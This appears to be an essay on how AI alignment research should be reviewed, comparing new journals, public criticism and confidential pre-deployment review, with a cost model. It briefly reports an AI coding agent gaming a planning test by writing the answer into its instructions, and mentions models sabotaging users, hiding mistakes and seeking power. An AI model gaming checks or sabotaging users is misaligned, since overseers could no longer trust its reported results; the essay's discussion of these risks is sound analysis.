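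The journal also promises a permanent, unchanging version of each article, a more conventional policy than ILIAD's organizers had imagined. They had considered letting authors update a published paper almost instantly, with the reviewed version still available, and arranging a new review if someone found a problem. A fixed version is easier to cite, but a mistake discovered later would presumably need a separate notice, which readers could miss.

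### A month from submission to publication

MacKinlay and Riedel aim to publish papers about a month after submission, though they say it will take longer at first. This will be hard because the proposed payment scale gives reviewers four weeks to report, and a reviewer who uses all four leaves almost no time for the editor's first decision, the discussion or any revisions. Most reviewers would have to finish early, for a bonus of only $100 a week. At ODYSSEY, the first reports were prompt but later replies were slow, so a bonus for the first report may not speed up the later replies.

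The Alignment Journal began by inviting selected papers and planned to open submissions to everyone in October 2026. It had published no papers when it announced this plan, so its one-month goal was untested. The managing editors have promised to publish data on turnaround times, reviewers' workloads and authors' satisfaction, and to continue only if the community's feedback is positive. Few journals make such promises, and the figures should show whether paying reviewers works better than random assignment did.

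### What the journal leaves out

The editors want claims that would still matter if any particular AI model, dataset or benchmark disappeared. They welcome theorems, formal frameworks and precise conceptual arguments. They also want refutations of published results and accounts of failed attempts to formalize an idea, which journals in many fields are reluctant to print.

The journal rejects benchmark papers, dataset papers, and evaluations of AI models' capabilities or tendencies without review, unless they include a theoretical or conceptual advance. Papers that report findings about a model's internals also need a formal claim about what such findings can establish. The journal says it welcomes rigorous studies of misalignment in the most advanced AI systems, so experiments are not excluded. But much of the work used to judge whether a current model is safe would have to be published elsewhere.

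MacKinlay and Riedel chose foundational research because people commonly say that existing conferences serve it badly. ILIAD's organizers had likewise avoided topics that already had good journals, including most research on the inner workings of AI models. A small journal with the right editors can also probably review a narrow subject better than a broad one.

Some readers of the announcement questioned the journal's scope. One thought "theoretical AI safety" would be a more accurate name, since some of this research concerns systems that would be safe without sharing human values. Another asked whether the journal would accept very speculative philosophy, which he considered central to the problem. An organizer replied that seeming even slightly lacking in rigor could hurt a new technical journal, but that there was no point in starting one that excluded the work that mattered.

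An organizer told a commenter that the journal doesn't plan to accept replications yet. He wanted to keep the opening scope tight and personally thought that replication mattered less in AI than in the physical sciences, but he acknowledged a strong case for it in general and left the decision to the editorial board. In a similar exchange about registered reports, which are accepted on the basis of the experimental plan, an organizer expected theoretical work to suffer less from selective publication than psychology has. That is probably right about proofs. It is less convincing for experiments on misalignment, where, as another commenter pointed out, critics accuse safety researchers of reporting only the most alarming failures.

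Readers also worried about funding and about floods of low-quality papers written by AI. One asked what would happen if AI companies offered to fund the journal, hoping to make evaluations more prestigious. An organizer answered that the risk of bias would outweigh the benefit, though the journal might consider personal donations from the companies' employees. A charitable fund, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, is paying for the first year. To discourage low-quality papers, one reader proposed that authors put down a deposit large enough to pay reviewers for rejecting a bad submission. In a later discussion, the Alignment Journal said that editors could reject such papers by hand for now, and that it didn't know how soon they would need automated help.

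### Reviews outside journals

The Unjournal, a nonprofit founded in 2023, publicly evaluates research without publishing it in a journal. Its specialists choose work that could affect important decisions, such as how charities spend their money. A manager recruits evaluators, usually two, who write detailed reports and rate the work numerically. The authors can respond, the evaluators can revise their reports, and the manager sums up the discussion. Because the research doesn't pass or fail, even a harsh assessment becomes public, which avoids the Alignment Journal's problem with rejected papers.

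The Unjournal has completed more than 55 of these packages. Each additional one costs about $1,700, including $450 for each evaluator. That figure leaves out most of the cost of running the organization, which spends 63 percent of its budget on staff and 20 percent on paying evaluators. Finding the right people and keeping the process moving seems to cost more than the reviews, and the Alignment Journal may face the same problem.

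The Unjournal's evaluations have changed at least one influential piece of work. A 2022 analysis that no journal had published strongly influenced GiveWell, which recommends charities, to increase its support for water treatment to more than $145 million in grants. The Unjournal's evaluators found the analysis useful but raised substantial problems with its methods and cost estimates. A new version adopted many of their suggestions. GiveWell said it found the suggestions useful, and ended up more confident in water chlorination. This is The Unjournal's own account, written partly to attract donors, but it describes a correction that reached the people who relied on the result.

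The Unjournal's work on AI has been more limited. It evaluated a survey of expert opinion on how companies should handle the safety of very advanced AI. Both evaluators rated the survey highly, but they raised concerns about who had answered it and noted that agreeing with a practice in the abstract is different from carrying it out. The Unjournal's delay over Ord's essay suggests that its process may be too slow. In April 2026 it asked its team about a faster, lighter process for AI governance research, and about whether to take on more technical safety research without duplicating the Alignment Journal's work.

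AI companies have also begun to ask outsiders to review their risk reports. In October 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published a pilot report on the risk that its models might sabotage their users. METR, a nonprofit that studies the abilities and risks of AI models, reviewed the report independently at Anthropic's request, and its review came out at the same time. METR broadly agreed that the risk was very low but not zero, and disputed some of the reasoning. The report covered models in use that summer, and Anthropic had released newer ones before publishing it.

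METR has continued to report on Anthropic. 80,000 Hours' *Archive* (2026), a career-advice nonprofit's list of articles, includes a November piece about a redacted METR report on the company. If a company shows a reviewer evidence that it won't publish, the reviewer may find mistakes that no referee or forum member could. But readers can't check the reviewer's conclusions against that evidence, and the company decides whom to invite and how much to show them.

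## Which form of review suits alignment research?

Alignment researchers have reasons to want both fast public criticism and slow formal review. AI systems change quickly, so a verdict that takes a year may concern models that nobody uses any more. But developers may act on a wrong claim about safety before anyone corrects it, which is a reason to check the claim first. How much each reason matters depends on the claim.

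### How fast results age

METR tracks AI progress by time horizon, the length of task that an AI model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long a skilled person needs for it. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the horizon's doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, while Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) put it at roughly four months. The current rate is uncertain because the best models have reached 16 hours, and METR considers readings above that unreliable with its current tasks.

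If the horizon doubles every four months, it grows by about a fifth during the one-month review the Alignment Journal aims for. It quadruples in eight months, roughly the time ILIAD needed for its first issue. It grows eightfold in a year, the upper end of Elton's range for ordinary journals.

Older findings can remain true as models become more capable. If researchers show that some kind of training teaches a model to hide its mistakes, it may do the same to the model's successors, or the problem may disappear in the next version. Someone has to repeat the experiment on each new model to find out. The doubling time is therefore only a rough guide to how soon a result goes out of date.

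Some researchers don't write papers at all. One reason, according to the researcher Jacob Hilton, cited in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, is that people who expect very powerful AI soon may not think a paper is worth the time. *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026*, the research group FAR.AI's account of a meeting, adds that AI systems increasingly do AI research themselves, which leaves people less time to make those systems reliable.

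But expert review doesn't have to be as slow as it usually is. *An alignment journal coming soon* attributes the slowness of existing venues mainly to inertia. A referee may need a few days to read a paper closely, and most of the remaining months go to finding referees, waiting for them and starting again at another journal. The need for speed is therefore a much stronger argument against how most journals work now than against having experts check papers.

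### What a mistake costs

Philosophers of science use Carl Hempel's term "inductive risk" for the risk of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one. People should demand stronger evidence before acting on a claim if accepting it would do great harm were it false, as when a company is deciding whether to let an AI system run a power grid.

Delay also has a downside. If referees spend four months reviewing a better way to detect deception in AI models, developers who wait for the verdict keep using a worse one.

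Review before publication also protects only the people who wait for it. An AI company can act on its own researchers' findings the day they report them internally, so a journal that holds back the paper only keeps other researchers from seeing it. To make sure that experts check a safety claim before anyone depends on it, a company or a government has to delay deployment.

### One good idea or one false assurance?

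Alignment may be a strong-link problem, in which the best contributions decide the outcome, or a weak-link problem, in which the worst ones do. This partly determines whether to worry more about missing good work or letting through bad work.

People who want the field to grow often treat it as a strong-link problem, in which progress depends on the best work. One EA Forum appeal for thousands more researchers suggested that a newcomer might be only a year away from the crucial insight. If they are right, referees do the most damage when they reject a strange paper that is correct.

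Eliezer Yudkowsky comes close to the weak-link view in *AGI ruin a list of lethalities*, where he writes that "failing on the first really dangerous try is fatal." Scientists can usually discard a bad theory and carry on, but he thinks people would not survive this kind of failure to learn from it. *Useful Does Not Mean Secure* argues that making AI systems slightly more transparent doesn't necessarily make them more secure. In computer security, an attacker needs only one way in, so closing some of the gaps may achieve nothing.

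In another discussion, a critic objected to comparing alignment with computer security, because an attacker deliberately looks for gaps and the mathematics of training an AI does not. The critic thought the comparison makes sense once somebody has built an AI that works against its makers, but that researchers should concentrate on not building one. The critic thought researchers could do that by trial and error, as in other sciences, and had already made enormous progress.

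Mastroianni's claim in *Science is a strong-link problem* (Experimental History) doesn't commit him to either side. His examples of weak-link problems include nuclear proliferation, where it helps little if France guards its weapons better while a rogue state gets hold of some. Someone could accept everything he says about science and still want strict checks on the most dangerous AI systems.

Two commenters disagreed about how many companies or governments should try to build AI with human-level abilities. One compared each project to drawing a ball from an urn that contains safe and dangerous AIs. This commenter wanted as few draws as possible, because a single dangerous AI could be catastrophic and they thought attack is easier than defense. The other replied that one responsible company could help everyone, for example by sharing an alignment method or producing convincing evidence that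 ordinary training leads AI systems to seek power. This commenter expected one good project to matter more than one bad one for the next few years, but thought this could easily reverse once AI could design world-ending weapons.

Both commenters could be right, because discovering a method and relying on it are different problems. Suppose researchers have 100 ideas, each with an independent 1 percent chance of solving an important part of alignment. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. More ideas would raise that chance, and the failures waste little more than researchers' time. Now suppose companies release 100 AI systems, each relying on an assurance that has an independent 1 percent chance of being disastrously wrong. The chance of at least one disaster is also about 63 percent, and more releases with assurances of the same quality would raise it.

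Whether one false assurance is enough to cause a disaster depends on the other safeguards. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) start from the premise that every alignment technique can fail under some conditions, which is why the field increasingly favors "defense in depth," or using several techniques at once. Three safeguards that each fail 10 percent of the time will all fail together 0.1 percent of the time if their failures are independent, but 10 percent of the time if they share the same weakness.

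People disagree about how likely different safeguards are to fail together. In one online discussion, a researcher guessed that a huge amount of fairly ordinary machine-learning research, done very well, could reduce the risk of an AI takeover from 50 percent to 5 percent. A commenter thought this was too optimistic because the different measures would tend to work or fail together. A reviewer who examines one safeguard at a time could approve them all without noticing that they depend on the same assumption. For a company that relies on several safeguards, the claim that they fail independently may need the most careful review.

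### Four kinds of claim

Alignment researchers make several kinds of claims that differ in who can check them, how long they stay relevant and how much harm a mistake does.

| Claim | Who can check it | How soon it ages | What an error costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem | A few specialists, or a computer if the proof is in a language such as Lean | Slowly, though its assumptions may stop fitting real systems | Mostly wasted research |
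| Experiment on a current model | Anyone with the model, the code and enough computing power | Often within months | Misdirected research or a faulty safeguard |
| Forecast or conceptual argument | Many people can comment, but few can settle it | Forecasts in months or years, arguments more slowly | Sometimes years of work on a false premise |
| Assurance on which a deployment rests | Mainly people the company lets in | When the system or its use changes | Possibly harm that nobody can undo |

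A theorem can usually wait for formal review, especially if a preprint is available in the meantime. Checking a proof takes expertise and many hours, which a forum can't be relied on to supply. Cohen's theorem, for example, drew a single comment. If a computer can check the steps, referees can concentrate on whether the assumptions describe any AI system that someone might build. Herrmann's reviewer abstract for Demski's paper did this well. A correct theorem can still mislead people who repeat its conclusion without its assumptions, so a public note about those assumptions may help readers more than the journal's acceptance of the paper.

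Experiments on current models need to be checked sooner. *Can we safely automate alignment research* describes much of this work as similar to normal science, where researchers can test each other's claims against evidence. It is probably best to publish the experiments at once, with the code and the model's answers, so that others can rerun them while the model is still available. Formal review can follow, but a paper that only referees can see may be out of date before anyone else can test it.

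An experiment can also run perfectly and measure the wrong thing. At the Seoul workshop, one speaker described asking an AI coding agent to improve the instructions for a simple planning task. The agent got a perfect score by writing the answer into the instructions. Someone who saw only the score would have thought the planner had improved, but reading the instructions would have revealed the trick. A commenter on the essay about automating alignment research suspected that some alignment experiments don't measure what their authors think they do. Rerunning the code wouldn't reveal this problem, so alignment papers need critics who question the interpretation as well as people who reproduce the numbers.

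Forecasts and conceptual arguments are harder to check. The same essay classes conceptual research with philosophy and futurism, because it can't be evaluated mainly by experiments or formal proofs, and people have a much weaker record of reaching agreement in such fields. Two referees may reject such a paper only because they hold a different view. It makes more sense to publish the argument with signed or commissioned criticism and let readers compare them.

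Forum members can do much of this quickly, but they may share the author's assumptions. Paying one decision theorist to read Yudkowsky's post on coherent agents might have avoided most of the four-year wait for Thornley's objection. Lorenzo Pacchiardi, one of the advisers whose suggestions The Unjournal (2026) collected, proposes asking reviewers only about very specific points on which a paper depends, so that an hour's work would be useful. An hour is too short to assess the whole AI 2027 model but might be enough to notice that one version of its growth curve reaches infinity within a few years.

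Readers can eventually check a forecast against what happened, and a forum can keep the original prediction next to the outcome. But someone who changes career or policy because of a forecast for 2030 has to act before knowing whether it was right, so critics still have to examine the reasoning.

Assurances used to justify deploying a system need the most scrutiny before anyone acts on them. They often take the form of a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Toward Safety Case Inspired Basic Research* argues that AI safety needs basic research with a clear practical purpose, so that work relevant to industry also has solid foundations. If a safety case depends on an untested theory, such as one about how a model's goals form during training, a reviewer can check every measurement in it and still not know whether the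 system is safe.

These assurances also become outdated when the model or its use changes. In a January 2026 blog post, AIGI, an AI governance group at Oxford, points out that developers currently train a model, freeze it, evaluate it and then deploy it. If the model keeps learning after deployment, the evaluation no longer describes the system in use. Reviewers would then have to repeat their work as the system changes, and a one-time certificate could make users less careful. Even if the model stays frozen, giving it new tools or letting it work without supervision can invalidate an assurance that was sound for its original use.

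Ordinary journals don't review technical reports or the model cards in which companies describe their models' abilities and risks. The Unjournal collected a suggestion from David Manheim that both get fast peer review. This would let independent experts comment on many more of the documents that companies and governments use. It would help most if the reviewers reported before a model's release. METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's risk report came when people were already using the models.

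### Too few independent reviewers

Few people can judge any given piece of alignment research. The commenter who described the urn guessed that fewer than 500 people, and maybe none, could verify a complicated technical argument that one family of AI systems was aligned and another was not. The other commenter replied that this is quite common with safety arguments, and that everyone else can defer to a government institute or regulator. Deferring works only if outsiders can tell which experts deserve their trust, and they can't learn that from a forum's vote count.

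Finding the right reviewers for each paper is harder than finding enough time for reviewing. The three people who best understand a proof may include its author's former supervisor and closest rival. The workload is more manageable. If an average paper has three authors and needs three reviews, a researcher who co-writes four papers a year has to review four in return. The Alignment Journal's organizers think researchers should spend up to a quarter of their working time on reviewing, which would be more than enough.

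Editors can look in neighboring fields for reviewers with fewer personal ties, but the organizers say that people at traditional journals often don't know the alignment literature or the problems behind it. They describe the reviewer pool at machine-learning conferences as restricted, rushed and poorly motivated. A sensible compromise is to pair an alignment researcher with an outside specialist and tell each which part of the paper to check. The outsider might assess the statistics or the decision theory while the alignment researcher judges whether the result bears on real AI systems.

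A junior researcher may hesitate to criticize someone who could later hire them, and the journal's organizers want to keep reviewers anonymous during the process partly to prevent retaliation. They acknowledge that anonymity also lets people write careless reviews without consequences or unfairly block a good paper. In a public comment thread, readers can see a biased objection and answer it, but the people with the most to lose may stay silent.

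AI companies have a more direct interest in the outcome, since they employ many of the relevant experts and earn money from the systems these experts assess. Their incentives also affect what gets studied, and neither referees nor forum members can review work that was never done. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) examines which areas of safety research companies are likely to pursue, partly so that governments and philanthropists can decide what else to support. It suggests that universities may be particularly well suited to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model computes its answers.

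Outsiders also lack access to many of the systems. Transformer notes that less than a decade ago a university laboratory could train a language model on a handful of graphics processors. Frontier work has since moved to companies. An outsider can usually send questions to a company's model but can't inspect its training data or internal workings, and may not be able to repeat an experiment after the company withdraws the model. Public critics can do much more when companies release a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior. But this also gives the model to people who may misuse it, so it isn't a good solution for the most dangerous systems.

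A few reviewers need confidential access to those systems before deployment. Readers would have more reason to trust these reviewers if someone other than the company chose them and they could publish their conclusions without its approval. The company could still remove details that would help an attacker. Public criticism of the published version would remain useful, particularly for finding weak reasoning, but it couldn't replace the confidential review.

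### An illustration with invented numbers

A simple calculation shows the trade-off between speed and stakes. The numbers are invented, though the referees' success rate resembles the one in the BMJ trials. A paper has a probability *p* = 0.3 of being wrong. Each month that people rely on a wrong claim does harm *s*, and each month's delay to a sound claim does harm *b* = 2. Public critics catch a share *k* = 0.1 of errors after *t* = 0.5 months. Referees catch a share *q* = 0.3 after *L* = 4 months. An error that everyone misses stays uncorrected for *T* = 24 months.

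If only public critics look for errors, an error stands for an average of *M* = *kt* + (1 − *k*)*T*, or 21.65 months. The expected cost per paper under three arrangements is then:

| Arrangement | Formula | *s* = 10 | *s* = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public criticism alone | *psM* | 65 | 650 |
| Review first, then publication and public criticism | (1 − *p*)*bL* + *p*(1 − *q*)*sM* | 51 | 460 |
| Publication at once, with review alongside | *ps*[*kt* + (1 − *k*)(*qL* + (1 − *q*)*T*)] | 49 | 488 |

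Public criticism alone does worst in both cases, because critics miss 90 percent of the errors. When a wrong claim causes a loss of 10 a month, publishing at once with review alongside leads to a slightly smaller total loss than waiting, because people can use the sound results immediately. At 100 a month, waiting is better, because relying for four months on an error that referees would have caught causes a large loss. The two arrangements lead to equal losses when *s* is about 17, or roughly eight and a half times the monthly loss from delay.

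If the paper attracts many capable critics (*k* = 0.8), the losses at *s* = 10 fall to about 16 for public criticism alone, 17 for review first and 12 for review alongside, so public criticism alone now does better than waiting for referees. At *s* = 100 the losses are 156, 115 and 120, so waiting is still best, though by less. Waiting now becomes worthwhile at about *s* = 52, up from 17.

At the other extreme, *k* is zero if outsiders can't examine the evidence at all. Many assurances about unreleased AI systems come close to this. With *s* = 100, the total loss is then 720 for public criticism alone, 510 for review first and 540 for review alongside. A fixed monthly loss can't represent a disaster that no later correction would undo, so these figures understate the case for waiting.

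Improving the referees helps more than hurrying them. With *k* = 0.1 and *s* = 10, shortening review from four months to one reduces the cost of reviewing first from 51 to 47. Doubling the share of errors that referees catch, from 30 to 60 percent, reduces it to 32, even if review still takes four months. Most of the cost comes from errors that nobody finds for two years, and faster review does little about them if it misses the same errors.

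The calculation leaves out the reviewers' time. At *s* = 10, adding review alongside public criticism saves about 16 units per paper when critics catch a tenth of the errors, as with the neglected paper, but less than 4 when they catch four-fifths, as with the famous one. If each review took 10 units of experts' time, it would be worthwhile only for the neglected paper. Editors with few reviewers should therefore be willing to assign them to important work that nobody is discussing, although a famous paper with high enough stakes would still justify a review.

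The formulas also assume that referees never reject sound work. If review before publication delayed one sound paper in ten by an extra 24 months, the loss at *s* = 10 would rise only slightly for ordinary papers worth 2 a month, from about 51 to 54. But a paper with an idea that solved a central problem would be worth far more, which favors letting authors publish new ideas before referees have approved them.

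Finally, the formulas assume that everyone stops relying on a claim as soon as somebody catches the error, which the citation studies suggest is far too optimistic. If half of the reliance continued for the full 24 months despite the correction, then at *s* = 10 and *k* = 0.1 the loss from review alongside would rise from 49 to 60, while the loss from review first would rise only from 51 to 54. Waiting would then be the better choice even at these modest stakes, because an error that referees stop before publication never has to be corrected in other people's work.
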